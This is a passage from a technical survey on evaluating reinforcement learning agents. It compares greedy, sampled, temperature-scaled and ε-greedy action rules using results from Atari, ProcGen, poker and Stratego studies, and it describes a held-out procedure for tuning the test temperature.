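They said the division was to prevent numerical overflow, but it also cancels the reward scale. With their setting of $\sigma=3$, the Breakout values above give 74%, 22% and 4% at any reward scale. The drawback is that the top action is always $e^3$, or about 20, times as likely as the bottom one. With three actions, the worst always has at least a 2.4% chance of being chosen, whether it is slightly worse than the best or loses the game immediately.

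### The trained policy and the tested policy

A2C and PPO belong to a family called policy-gradient methods. They play with sampled actions, and after each batch of play they raise the probability of actions that led to more reward than expected. Written out, they try to increase

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\text{total reward}\right],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. This is the average score of sampled play. The greedy version of the same network is a different policy, and it never plays a training game. A good greedy score is a common side effect of this training, but the algorithm does not measure it or directly improve it.

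*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) analyses a problem with only one situation and a fixed reward for each action. If one action is best, the ideal policy always plays it, so sampled and greedy play would be identical after perfect training. Partway through training, their scores can differ widely. Suppose three actions give rewards of 0.2, 1.0 and 0.9, and the policy plays them with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Sampled play averages 0.65, while greedy play always takes the first action and gets 0.2. The two good actions have a combined probability of 0.6, but the first action is still the most likely single choice.

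Greedy and sampled scores can also differ in long games for two reasons. First, a greedy agent follows a narrow line of play and can reach screens that the sampling agent seldom met, where the network has had little training. Second, many implementations give the agent a small bonus for keeping its action probabilities spread out, to make it explore. While that bonus lasts, training aims for a partly random policy, so more training does not close the gap.

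Agents that learn action values have a mismatch of a different kind. DQN uses a method called Q-learning, which moves the value of the action just taken towards

$$r + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b),$$

where $r$ is the reward, $s'$ the next situation and $\gamma$ the discount factor. The maximum assumes that the agent will play its best action from then on, so DQN estimates the values of greedy play even though it explores with random moves while learning. Testing it with ε = 0.05 adds mistakes that its values do not allow for. Sarsa, the method that Elfwing and colleagues used, puts $Q(s',a')$ in place of the maximum, with $a'$ the action the agent actually took next. Its values therefore include the cost of its own random moves. In Q\*bert, Sarsa would learn that the edge of the pyramid is a dangerous place for an agent that sometimes hops at random. Q-learning would rate it as safe, and it is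 safe for a greedy agent. So greedy testing matches what DQN learned, and testing with the training amount of randomness matches what Sarsa learned.

In robotics and other control problems where the action is a continuous quantity, such as a motor's force, researchers deliberately train with randomness and then remove it. Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, point out that real applications often need predictable behaviour for safety and traceability. Their method trains a policy made of a fixed rule plus random noise, then switches the noise off at the end. They prove that this reaches the best deterministic policy, given certain conditions on the noise and on the shape of the learning problem. This gives some reason to expect that greedy play can work at test time, but the proof assumes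 that the user wants the best deterministic policy, and nobody has shown that its conditions hold for a deep network learning Atari games from screens.

### When sampling wins

Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook contains a small example in which every deterministic policy fails, and *Policy Optimization with Stochastic Mirror Descent* (2019) reproduces it. A corridor has three squares and then an exit. The agent starts in square 1, can move left or right, and loses a point for every step. In squares 1 and 3 the moves work normally (moving left in square 1 leaves the agent where it is). In square 2 they are reversed, so choosing right moves the agent left. All three squares look the same to the agent, so it must use the same probability $p$ of going right in each.

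Let $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ be the expected total score from each square. Then

$$\begin{aligned} v_1 &= -1 + p\,v_2 + (1-p)\,v_1,\\ v_2 &= -1 + p\,v_1 + (1-p)\,v_3,\\ v_3 &= -1 + (1-p)\,v_2, \end{aligned}$$

and solving for the starting square gives

$$v_1 = -\frac{4-2p}{p(1-p)}.$$

The best probability of going right is $p = 2-\sqrt2$, or about 0.59, which scores about −11.7. Tossing a fair coin does almost as well, at −12. An agent that always goes right moves between squares 1 and 2 forever, and one that always goes left never leaves square 1. Both score minus infinity unless a time limit ends the episode. An ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 does finish, but it can only use $p=0.95$, which scores about −44, or $p=0.05$, which scores about −82.

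Suppose a policy-gradient agent has learned the best policy exactly. Its logit for right is then only 0.35 higher than its logit for left. Lowering the temperature at test time, which might look like a harmless way to clean up its play, has this effect:

| Temperature | Probability of right | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | −11.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | −12.0 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | −15.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.97 | −70.1 |
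| Greedy | 1 | Never finishes |

Other problems have the same property as the corridor. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) constructs a problem with $K$ possible actions and positions that all look alike to the agent, and shows that any best policy without memory gives all $K$ actions some probability. The best probabilities are higher for the actions that the agent needs close to the reward.

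An agent that counted its steps would not need randomness in the corridor. It could play right, left, right and finish with −3, far better than any sampled policy. Sampling helps there because it makes up for information the agent lacks. How often sampling helps in this way in Atari games depends on how much the agent's view of the screen leaves out, and most agents see only the last few frames.

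A greedy agent can also get stuck when it sees everything, if its network is wrong about one situation. For example, a Breakout agent may never press fire. Hu and colleagues saw something similar when they added a wall to a level their agent had trained on. The greedy version got trapped in a corner and averaged −1.2 points, while the version with scaled softmax escaped and averaged 105.8.

### When one slip is fatal

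Sampling does badly in games where a single wrong move ends the episode. If the agent slips with probability $q$ at each of $n$ steps, the chance of at least one slip is

$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

If an agent has a probability $q = 0.001$ of making a game-ending mistake at each step, the chance that it makes one is about 10% over 100 steps, 63% over 1,000, and 99% over 4,500. An agent makes 4,500 decisions in five minutes of an Atari game at one decision every four frames. Over $n$ steps, it survives an average of $(1-(1-q)^n)/q$ steps, or 989 of the 4,500. If points come at a steady rate, an agent that makes the right move 99.9% of the time therefore scores only 22% of what it would score without mistakes.

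Softmax always leaves some probability on every action. At $T=1$, the network needs a logit gap of nearly 14 to reduce a fatal move to one chance in a million against a single good alternative, and training widens the gap more and more slowly as slips become rare. Halving the temperature halves the gap required, and a cut-off removes the move entirely. With ε-greedy play over $K$ actions, each fatal action keeps a probability of at least $\varepsilon/K$ per decision, however long the agent trains. For ε = 0.05 and all eighteen joystick actions, this minimum is 0.28%, so an agent that passes through 100 moments with exactly one fatal action each has a 24% chance of dying from a random move. Elfwing and colleagues found that about two random actions per game cut their best Asteroids agent's score by roughly a quarter compared with greedy play.

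In most games, an agent can recover from a mistake on most moves. A Breakout paddle that moves the wrong way while the ball is at the top of the screen has plenty of time to come back. The effect of occasional mistakes on the score depends on how many moments there are when a mistake cannot be undone. That number varies between games and between agents, since a careful agent may avoid such moments.

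### Games against an opponent who adapts

A human opponent can learn to predict a player's actions and exploit them, which an Atari game does not do. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, an opponent who knows that a player always throws rock will throw paper every time. The only policy that an opponent cannot exploit is to throw each of the three with probability one third.

Game theorists call a random mixture of this kind a mixed strategy. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy is guaranteed at least a fixed average result, the value of the game. Ganzfried, Sandholm and Waugh (2012), in *Strategy Purification and Thresholding*, define the worst-case exploitability of a strategy $\sigma_i$ as the distance it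 can fall short of that guarantee:

$$\text{expl}(\sigma_i) = v_i - \min_{\sigma_{-i}} u_i(\sigma_i,\sigma_{-i}),$$

where $v_i$ is the value of the game to player $i$, $u_i$ is the player's average payoff and $\sigma_{-i}$ is the opponent's strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, the value is 0. A nearly perfect agent that plays rock 34% of the time and the other two 33% each has an exploitability of 0.01. Its greedy version always plays rock, and has an exploitability of 1, the largest possible. A tiny error in training thus becomes a complete failure if the experimenter switches to greedy play.

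Chess and Go are different because both players see the whole board. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) note in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that a player can safely choose the best move every time in such turn-taking games, but that this no longer holds when players have hidden information. However, two deterministic programs that always start from the same position can produce only two different games, one for each choice of who moves first, so repeating the test adds no information, as with a greedy agent in a fixed Atari game.

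Ganzfried and colleagues found that sampling from the full learned policy is often not the best choice in poker, although the rock-paper-scissors example suggests it would be, since each player's cards are hidden. Two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em has about $10^{71}$ states, too many to solve. Poker programs of the time therefore solved a smaller, simplified game, in which, for example, several different hands counted as the same, and used the resulting probabilities in the real game. Ganzfried and colleagues suspected that these probabilities fitted the simplified game too closely, and tested two changes. Thresholding removes actions whose probability is below a cut-off and rescales the rest, as in the trimming formula above. Purification plays the most likely action, as greedy selection does, but chooses at random between exact ties.

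A small game in their paper illustrates how purification can help. The row player chooses U or D and the column player L, M or R, and the payoffs to the row player are:

| | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 2 | 0 | −10 |
| D | 0 | 1 | −1 |

If the simplified game leaves out R, its equilibrium has the row player choose U one third of the time. In the real game the opponent plays R, and that strategy loses 4 points on average, while purification always chooses D and loses 1 point. Ganzfried and colleagues also show that purification can be worse by any amount in some games, so theory alone doesn't justify using it.

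The experiments mostly favoured purification. In 1.5 million random games with four moves per player, simplified by dropping one move from each side, it improved the result in 17% of cases, worsened it in 11% and made no difference in the rest. In Leduc Hold'em, a toy poker game with a six-card deck, it helped 19 of 24 strategies from simplified games when they were tested against a perfect opponent. The best strategy lost 43.8 thousandths of a bet per hand before purification, and the best purified one lost 1.9. The five failures all involved the crudest simplification, in which at least one player could not tell a jack from a king before the shared card appeared.

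They also entered the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition with two programs that were identical apart from this step. The one that used purification won the contest for total winnings and beat the other, which used a cut-off of 0.15, head to head. But of the 17 programs whose makers described them, 15 played a fixed strategy throughout, so they would not have adapted to exploit predictable play.

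To check the worst case, Ganzfried and colleagues computed the exploitability of two programs in the limit version of Texas Hold'em, in which the sizes of bets are fixed. GS6 was their own and Hyperborean came from the University of Alberta. The figures are in thousandths of a big blind (a forced bet) per hand, and lower is better:

| Cut-off | GS6 | Hyperborean |
|---|---|---|
| None | 463.6 | 235.2 |
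| 0.05 | 326.1 | 243.7 |
| 0.15 | 318.5 | 258.5 |
| 0.25 | 335.0 | 277.8 |
| Purified | 349.9 | 437.2 |

Any trimming made GS6 harder to exploit, and a moderate cut-off worked best. Hyperborean became easier to exploit with every increase in trimming, and purification nearly doubled its exploitability. Ganzfried and colleagues suggest that trimming helps most when the simplified game is crude, which fits Hyperborean's lower exploitability before trimming. Two programs are too few to establish this, and *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (2015) still described the theory of why these methods work as relatively undeveloped.

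Perolat and colleagues built DeepNash to play the board game Stratego, in which each player places 40 pieces in secret, so strong play requires bluffing and randomness. The training method aims at an approximate Nash equilibrium, and the resulting policy is random in most positions. Training also left small probabilities on obvious blunders. A game can last 2,000 moves, or 1,000 per player, so an opponent who knew of this weakness could make harmless waiting moves until DeepNash blundered. If DeepNash had a 1 in 1,000 chance of blundering on each move, it would blunder at least once in 63% of the longest games.

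Perolat and colleagues removed every action with a probability below 0.03 from DeepNash's policy and rescaled the rest. Starting with the most likely action, they then rounded each probability up to a multiple of 1/16 (1/32 when placing pieces) until the total reached 1. A policy of 0.55, 0.41, 0.02 and 0.02 becomes 0.57 and 0.43 after the cut-off, and 10/16 and 6/16 after rounding. Both serious options survive, so the agent remains hard to predict. They chose not to trim further because opponents can exploit a policy that is too deterministic. With this and a few other corrections, DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games against strong human players.

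One of those corrections removed moves that a short look-ahead identified as clear mistakes, and another tracked which pieces an opponent probably did not have. Neither significantly raised DeepNash's win rate against a copy of itself without the correction, but they seemed to prevent errors against people. A test against the wrong opponent can therefore miss the benefit of changing the action rule.

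Ataraxos, a later Stratego program presented in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025), keeps the randomness and relies on search to reduce mistakes. It guesses the opponent's hidden pieces many times, plays out each candidate move from those guesses, and averages the results. It then shifts its probabilities towards the moves that did well, with a penalty for moving too far from the original policy. It samples its move from these new probabilities, but samples its starting arrangement of pieces straight from the network without trimming. Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated human player, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. During training, Sokota and colleagues had to reduce the randomness of the policy gradually, because reducing it too fast often made the program easy to exploit.

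They played as many as 20 games partly because of this randomness. When strong play requires taking chances, a good player beats a better one more often than in chess, so a short match is weaker evidence of who is stronger.

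## How much the choice of action rule changes scores

An experimenter can measure the effect of the action rule without new training by testing one set of finished weights under each rule and comparing the average scores. Because the weights are the same, luck in training affects every rule alike. Few studies have done this, and most of them are recent. Changing the rule made almost no difference in some games, but in others it raised the score by half or dropped a competent agent below random play.

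### Eleven rules on eight Atari games

Jang, Yang and Choi (2025), in *Stochastic Policies, Deterministic Minds*, trained five PPO agents on each of eight Atari games, for 10 million steps per agent. Each of the 40 agents then played 100 games under each of eleven rules. One rule was greedy play, and five were softmax at temperatures from 0.1 to 10. A "linear" rule subtracts the lowest logit from all the logits and uses the results as weights, which keeps the order of the actions but makes the choice much more random. The other four rules drop the one or two lowest-rated actions and then apply softmax at $T=1$ or the linear rule. These are the average scores for greedy play and the lower temperatures:

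| Game | Greedy | T = 0.1 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 1,008 | 984 | 1,106 | 1,056 |
| Boxing | 98.2 | 98.1 | 98.0 | 96.6 |
| Breakout | 154 | 198 | 242 | 205 |
| Enduro | 775 | 787 | 780 | 678 |
| Freeway | 21.4 | 21.4 | 21.4 | 22.0 |
| Kung Fu Master | 22,803 | 31,318 | 19,290 | 13,740 |
| Pong | 21.00 | 20.99 | 20.95 | 20.84 |
| Q\*bert | 3,894 | 3,778 | 3,440 | 2,405 |

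Switching from greedy play to sampling at temperature $T=1$ changed scores by between −40% (Kung Fu Master) and +33% (Breakout). No temperature was best for every game. On Breakout, scores were highest at $T=0.5$, 57% above greedy play. On Kung Fu Master, they were 37% above greedy play at $T=0.1$ and 15% below it at $T=0.5$.

Jang and colleagues count greedy play as the best rule in three games (Boxing, Pong and Q\*bert) and a rule with some randomness as best in five. Several of these differences are too small to show which rule is better. On Boxing, greedy play led $T=0.1$ by 0.06 points. On Enduro, $T=0.1$ led greedy play by 12 points, which is about one standard error even if all 500 games per rule were independent. They also picked each winner from eleven averages and took its score from the same games, which favours rules that scored well by chance, though they advise other researchers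 to choose the rule on held-out seeds.

In games with few actions, some of the eleven rules are equivalent to greedy play, so comparing their scores with the greedy score gives an estimate of the evaluation noise. In Breakout, which has four actions, if the agent drops two and subtracts the lower of the remaining logits, all the weight falls on the top action. This rule scored 146, and ordinary greedy play scored 154. That difference is due to chance, so the 88-point gain at $T=0.5$ is too large to be evaluation noise.

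The same check fails for Freeway, which has three actions. Dropping the two lowest leaves only the top one, so this rule should be identical to greedy play, yet it scored 22.03 and greedy play scored 21.41. The best Freeway rule scored 22.06, so its lead over greedy play is about the same size as this discrepancy. Either the code didn't do what the description implies, or something else differed between the tests. In both cases, the Freeway scores are not evidence for adding randomness.

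The effects on Breakout, Kung Fu Master and Q\*bert are much larger than the random variation expected over 500 games, but each was measured on only five agents. Breakout scores fell into a low cluster and a high one, and agents that sampled at $T=1$ scored in the low cluster less often. Jang and colleagues don't publish scores for individual agents, so the gain may have come from all five or from one or two whose greedy play got stuck. They also don't report whether the games had sticky actions, which would change how often a greedy agent repeats the same losing sequence.

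They also report that randomness makes scores less stable, as measured by the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). Their most striking example is Pong, where the coefficient rose from 0.00 under greedy play to 2.90 under the linear rule with two actions dropped. The mean score under that rule was only 2.80, and the standard deviation was about 8 points. A Pong score is the agent's points minus the opponent's, so it can be anywhere from −21 to 21, and the coefficient grows without limit as the mean approaches zero. Adding 21 to every score would leave the play unchanged and cut the coefficient to 0.34. Greedy play was less stable in two games where scores are never negative. Its coefficient was 0.96 on Breakout, against 0.59 at $T=0.5$, and 0.54 on Kung Fu Master, against 0.23.

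To explain why randomness can hurt, Jang and colleagues looked at the value function $V$, the part of a PPO network that predicts future reward from the current screen. After each move they computed the one-step error

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s),$$

which is negative when things went worse than predicted. On Kung Fu Master at $T=2$, the error averaged −10.67 after the actions the agent rated least likely. They conclude that the value function has overfitted to the agent's usual moves and is too optimistic about the rest. That conclusion doesn't follow. $V(s)$ predicts the average result of the agent's usual mixture of actions. Even if $V$ were perfectly accurate, the average error after action $a$ would be $Q(s,a)-V(s)$, which is negative for every action worse than that average, and the actions that a trained agent rates lowest are mostly of that kind. The scores in the table stand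 either way.

### New levels and the score of random play

ProcGen is a set of sixteen simple games with randomly generated levels. Researchers train an agent on a fixed set of levels, test it on new levels from the same generator, and report the generalisation gap, which is the training-level score minus the new-level score. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) examines how the action rule changes this gap.

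Keshari trained PPO agents on eight of the games for 8 million steps, with 200 training levels. Two network designs with three seeds each made six runs per game. Every final checkpoint played 384 episodes on the training levels and 384 on a set of 100 new levels, once with actions sampled at $T=1$ and once greedily. A policy that picks uniformly among ProcGen's 15 actions played the same levels, to measure what chance alone earns. The first three columns of scores below are for new levels:

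| Game | Random play | Sampled | Greedy | Gap, sampled | Gap, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starpilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 | −0.23 | −1.26 |
| Fruitbot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 | 1.22 | 0.88 |
| Bigfish | 0.84 | 2.82 | 3.19 | 1.58 | 1.43 |
| Coinrun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 | 1.55 | 0.61 |
| Dodgeball | 0.47 | 1.09 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| Bossfight | 0.09 | 1.36 | 2.28 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
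| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 | 1.54 | 0.71 |

On Miner, sampled play scored five times as much as random play. Greedy play from the same weights scored about half as much as random play, and was below it in all six runs. On Fruitbot, greedy play outscored sampled play in all six runs, so no single correction factor converts one score into the other. Averaged over the eight games on ProcGen's usual normalised scale, the same 48 checkpoints scored 0.19 with sampling and 0.05 with greedy play.

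An episode of Heist gives either 10 points or 0, so the average scores correspond to finishing about 29% of the new levels for the sampling agents, about 32% for random play and about 5% for the greedy agents. Greedy play did worse than chance, and sampled play did no better. Without the random-play score, a reader could easily conclude that sampling inflates the result sixfold.

Greedy play can shrink the generalisation gap without improving generalisation, even though researchers normally take a smaller gap as a sign of improvement. On Miner, greedy play cuts the gap from 1.55 to 0.61, but the greedy agents scored only 1.21 on the training levels, where random play scored 1.24. Their gap is small because they had almost no skill to lose on new levels. Greedy play also shrinks the gap on Heist, where the greedy agents scored below random play on both training and new levels.

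The Heist result was clearer after longer training. Keshari trained 12 more agents for 25 million steps, with many more games running in parallel. The score with sampled play rose to 6.94 on the training levels, where random play scored 3.54, but stayed at 3.00 on new levels, where random play scored 3.15. The gap between training and new levels was 3.94 with sampling and 2.62 with greedy play. The agents had learned the training levels, but no measurable skill carried over to new ones under either rule.

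Greedy play might fall below chance because an agent with only a slight preference in each situation repeats the same failing path, whereas random play sometimes finds the exit. No experiment has isolated this effect. A less likely explanation is that several of the 15 actions do the same thing. In Miner, for example, three actions move left, so an agent that favors moving left could split its probability among them and leave some other action with the highest probability. Keshari tested this by adding up the probabilities of equivalent actions and choosing greedily among the totals, but scores did not recover (0.47 in Miner and 0.08 in Heist).

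These agents were weak, which limits how far the result generalises. Their normalised scores were well below what standard training reaches, and on Heist the policy's average entropy (a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability) was still 95% of the maximum. But high entropy alone doesn't predict where greedy play fails. On Miner the entropy was 77% of the maximum, about the same as on Fruitbot, where greedy play did better than sampling. Better agents on Starpilot and Fruitbot, after 25 million steps, scored slightly higher with greedy play than with sampling (29.6 to 27.9 on Starpilot and 22.8 to 21.0 on Fruitbot). Keshari also acknowledges writing the plan for the statistical tests after seeing a first round of results. The choice of test hardly affects the Miner result, because the effect went in the same direction in every run.

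Keshari also read the released test code of twelve earlier ProcGen projects. Eleven test on new levels, and all of these sample the actions of their policy-gradient agents. Nine of the eleven don't set the rule where the test runs; three inherit sampling from a default setting, and six reuse the sampling code from training. Those six also report a running average over several versions of the agent, so their scores don't describe any single checkpoint. Keshari warns that test code labeled "deterministic" can still sample at every step. The name of a setting, or a statement in a paper based on that name, is therefore weak evidence of how an agent played.

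### When the rule changes which method wins

The action rule can help one method in a comparison and hurt the other. In *The Latent Bridge*, Li and Shi (2026) paired a fast model, which picks about 15 actions a second in Atari games, with a slower model that reasons about the game about once a second. They compared two ways of passing the slow model's advice to the fast one. The Text Bridge puts the slow model's written advice into the fast model's prompt. The Latent Bridge uses a small trained network to turn the slow model's internal activity directly into input for the fast model. Each method played 12 episodes per game, four from each of three seeds, which set the game's starting state.

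Under greedy play, many results did not vary between episodes. On Q\*bert, all 12 Text Bridge episodes scored 125 and all 12 Latent Bridge episodes scored 50. A standard significance test gives $p<0.001$ for this difference, although the 24 episodes contain only two different scores. Li and Shi point out that such a $p$-value is mechanical and gives no information about sampling error. When they sampled actions at $T=1$ instead, the Latent Bridge averaged 250, 188 and 123 on Q\*bert in three separate batches of 12 episodes, and the Text Bridge averaged 88 and 177 in two batches.

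Greedy scores were also misleading on Space Invaders. The fast model scored 107 alone, and adding a bridge appeared to hurt it badly, with scores of 18 for the text bridge and 15 for the Latent Bridge. With sampling at $T=1$, the fast model alone scored 107, the text bridge 108 and the Latent Bridge 117.

Across seven games, greedy testing gave the Latent Bridge four wins. Li and Shi then let each method use the action rule that suited it best, choosing from greedy play and several temperatures. To avoid choosing and scoring on the same episodes, they left out one seed at a time, picked the rule with the best average on the other two, and scored the seed they had left out. Two of the four wins disappeared. These are the scores in those four games and in Q\*bert, where greedy play had favoured the Text Bridge:

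| Game | Text, greedy | Latent, greedy | Text, tuned | Latent, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 408 | 628 | 401 | 628 |
| Road Runner | 475 | 608 | 475 | 608 |
| River Raid | 337 | 612 | 639 | 566 |
| Seaquest | 63 | 80 | 143 | 125 |
| Q\*bert | 125 | 50 | 185 | 146 |

On River Raid, the Text Bridge nearly doubled its score when it sampled its actions. The Latent Bridge went from leading by 275 points to trailing by 73, a deficit within the noise.

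The two remaining wins are not very secure either. On Ms. Pac-Man, one test gives $p=0.01$ and another gives 0.06, because the Latent Bridge's scores vary enormously between episodes. On Road Runner, the Text Bridge scored 608 in a separate run of the same setup, matching the Latent Bridge's score in the main comparison. Li and Shi attribute such shifts to tiny arithmetic differences in the slow model's output and still consider the direction of the result robust, which looks optimistic given how close the second run was.

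They also made one tuning choice outside the held-out procedure. For each game they had two versions of the fast model's output layer, and normally kept the one with which the Latent Bridge scored higher. This favours the Latent Bridge, although they argue that it cannot bias the comparison because the rule does not depend on the difference between the methods. On River Raid, the Latent Bridge had a large lead under greedy play with the version they kept, but the two methods were almost level with the other version.

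### Softmax and ε-greedy tests of older agents

The experiments so far all used agents that output logits. In 2017, Elfwing and colleagues ran a similar test on agents that learn action values. They took their best agent in each of three games and compared softmax play, at the low temperature reached by the end of training, with ε-greedy play at four values of ε. One of the games was SZ-Tetris, a difficult form of Tetris that uses only the S and Z pieces.

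| Rule | SZ-Tetris | Asterix | Asteroids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 326 | 104,299 | 15,833 |
| Greedy (ε = 0) | 332 | 102,890 | 15,091 |
| ε = 0.001 | 260 | 98,264 | 11,105 |
| ε = 0.01 | 71 | 66,113 | 3,536 |
| ε = 0.05 | 14 | 7,152 | 1,521 |

Softmax and greedy play scored within 5% of each other, although softmax chose an action other than the top-rated one about 31 times per game of Asteroids. It did so almost only when two actions had nearly equal values, so those choices had little effect on the score. With ε = 0.01, the agent made only about 12 random moves per game but scored 78% less than with softmax.

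The last row matters for comparisons with DQN, whose developers tested it with ε = 0.05. Elfwing and colleagues report best average scores of 100,322 on Asterix and 10,614 on Asteroids, against 6,012 and 1,629 for DQN. Under DQN's test rule, however, their best agents scored 7,152 and 1,521, roughly level with DQN. This doesn't show that the two algorithms are equally good. Elfwing's agents had trained with almost no random moves, so the 5% rate was new to them, and DQN wasn't tested greedily in this experiment. The published comparison mixes the effect of the algorithm with the effect of the test rule, and in these two games the test rule could account for nearly all of the difference. The evidence comes from one agent per game, and in the Atari games that agent was the better of only two.

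Sharma, Lakshminarayanan and Ravindran (2017), in *Learning to Repeat*, tested a range of mixtures of sampled and greedy play. Their agent, FiGAR, chooses an action and how many steps to repeat it, from 1 to 30. In their standard test, it sampled both choices from its probabilities 10% of the time and otherwise took the top-rated ones. They avoided fully greedy play because it would be deterministic. To check that 10% was not a lucky choice, they raised it in stages to 100% and plotted the scores. In most games, the score did not fall much compared with that of A3C, the algorithm FiGAR builds on. They attribute the larger falls to policies that stayed too spread out because training included a large bonus for randomness. They report these results only as curves, so the size of the changes is hard to state.

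They do give figures for how the agent's behaviour changed. In 32 of 33 games, the agent repeated its actions for longer on average when it always sampled. The average rose from 5 steps to 29 on Bowling and from 5 to 10 on Phoenix. The action rule can therefore change how an agent plays and how much computation it needs per game, even where the score stays about the same.

### Which score to report

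A textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), describes test play as usually greedy or ε-greedy with a small ε, depending on the benchmark. Jang and colleagues also treat greedy testing as the common practice, but Keshari found that the ProcGen code uses sampling throughout. Readers therefore can't assume which rule a paper used, and researchers can choose among three options, each with a reasonable defence.

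Researchers can score the policy as trained, which is the greedy policy for DQN and the partly random one for Sarsa. For PPO and similar methods, this means sampling at $T=1$, and the average score is the quantity that training is meant to raise. Nothing needs tuning, and the episodes differ from one another, so their spread carries information. In Miner, greedy testing would have classed six working agents as worse than chance. However, the $T=1$ score also includes whatever randomness the training bonus left in the policy. Reporting only $T=1$ for Jang's Q\*bert agents would understate what their networks can do by 38%. Two algorithms with different bonuses could also rank differently for that reason alone.

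Another option is to score the greedy policy. One argument for this is that exploration is a tool for learning, and nobody would deploy a trained agent that makes deliberate mistakes. Greedy play also puts action-value and logit agents under one rule, with no temperature to choose. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of two-player games, uses it for every method it compares, with 1,024 matches each against a fixed opponent. That opponent samples its moves, so the matches differ even though the tested agent is deterministic. A single-player game without sticky actions lacks this source of variation, which can lead to identical episodes, like Li and Shi's 12. Greedy play is also fragile when two actions are almost tied, because a very small change in the network can reverse the choice in thousands of situations.

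The third option is to tune the temperature on separate seeds, like any other setting, and report the value. This suits claims about how well an agent can be made to play. It also prevents a rule that happens to suit one method from determining the result of a comparison, as happened on River Raid. However, tuning requires more test games and can introduce bias. Tuned scores also depend on which temperatures the experimenter tried, and they are not comparable with untuned scores from older papers.

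In Jang's figures, the better of greedy play and $T=1$ scored within 5% of the best of all eleven rules in six of the eight games, but 15% below the best in Breakout and 27% below it in Kung Fu Master. For most purposes, then, reporting both the greedy and $T=1$ scores is the most informative choice. It needs one extra round of test games and no judgement, and a large difference between the two scores shows that the rule matters in that game. Tuning the rule is worth the trouble when a paper claims the highest achievable score, or when two methods seem to score best under different rules.

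### Tuning the temperature without bias

Experimenters need to choose a temperature on one set of data and measure its score on another, and the kind of separation needed depends on the claim. Li and Shi held out seeds that set the game's starting state, so their result applies only to the particular networks they had trained. A claim about an algorithm needs separate training runs, because the best temperature for one trained agent may not be best for another.

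With $n$ training runs, let $\hat J_i(T)$ be the average test score of run $i$ at temperature $T$, with $T=0$ standing for greedy play. For each run, choose the temperature that did best on all the others:

$$\hat T_{-i} = \arg\max_{T}\; \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i} \hat J_j(T).$$

Then score each run at the temperature that the other runs chose for it, and average:

$$\hat J_{\text{tuned}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat J_i\!\left(\hat T_{-i}\right).$$

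Run $i$ is not used to choose its own temperature, so a lucky score in that run cannot affect the choice. The result estimates the score a researcher would get by tuning the temperature on $n-1$ runs and then training a new agent.

An invented example with three runs and two rules:

| | Greedy | T = 0.5 | Best rule on the other two runs | Score that counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 100 | 210 | Greedy | 100 |
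| Run 2 | 240 | 190 | T = 0.5 | 190 |
| Run 3 | 260 | 230 | T = 0.5 | 230 |
| Mean | 200 | 210 | | 173 |

An experimenter who picked the better column would report 210. The held-out procedure, which chooses each run's rule from the other runs, gives 173, lower than the average under either rule. Run 1 got stuck under greedy play, and the choice of rule reflected this only when run 1 was among the runs used to make it. A result like this means that three runs are too few to tune on, so it is better to fix the rule in advance.

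In practice the steps are:

1. List the rules before testing, for example greedy play and temperatures of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Use the same list and the same number of test games for every method, including the older ones in the comparison. For action-value agents, list values of ε instead, since a temperature on action values depends on the size of the rewards.
2. Test every run under every rule in a game with sticky actions or some other source of randomness, so that greedy episodes differ. For five rules, 100 games of five minutes each come to 9 million frames per run, which is 4.5% of a standard 200-million-frame training run.
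3. Choose the temperature for each run from the other runs, as above, and compute the average.
4. Report that average with the list of rules, the temperatures chosen, and the plain scores at $T=1$ and under greedy play. If the temperatures chosen for different runs disagree widely, say so.
5. Check what the test code does by counting how often the agent takes an action other than its top-rated one. Under greedy play the count must be zero. Any other number means that the code is sampling, whatever its settings are called.

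Where the test uses new levels, as in ProcGen, the experimenter should choose the temperature on a third set of levels and then use it on both the training levels and the new ones. If the temperature is tuned on the new levels, the gap between the training and new-level scores no longer measures how the agent does on levels it was neither trained nor tuned on. The experimenter should also fix the seed that selects the levels, because otherwise ProcGen picks a different subset each time. When Keshari compared two network designs on Heist using three different draws of new levels, the $p$-value for the difference ranged from 0.028 to 0.27, even though the agents were the same.

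## Which checkpoint and which episodes to score

After settling how the agent picks its actions, the experimenter has to decide which weights to test and which games to count. DQN adjusts its network roughly ten million times during a standard run of 200 million frames, and it plays thousands of games along the way. Machado and colleagues describe four ways of turning all this into one number:

1. Test after training: freeze the final weights and average the scores of some test games.
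2. Test the best checkpoint: test the weights at regular intervals during training and report the best result.
3. Take the area under the learning curve, which amounts to averaging the score over the whole of training.
4. Average the last *k* episodes that the agent played while it was still learning, with no separate test.

### What each practice rewards and hides

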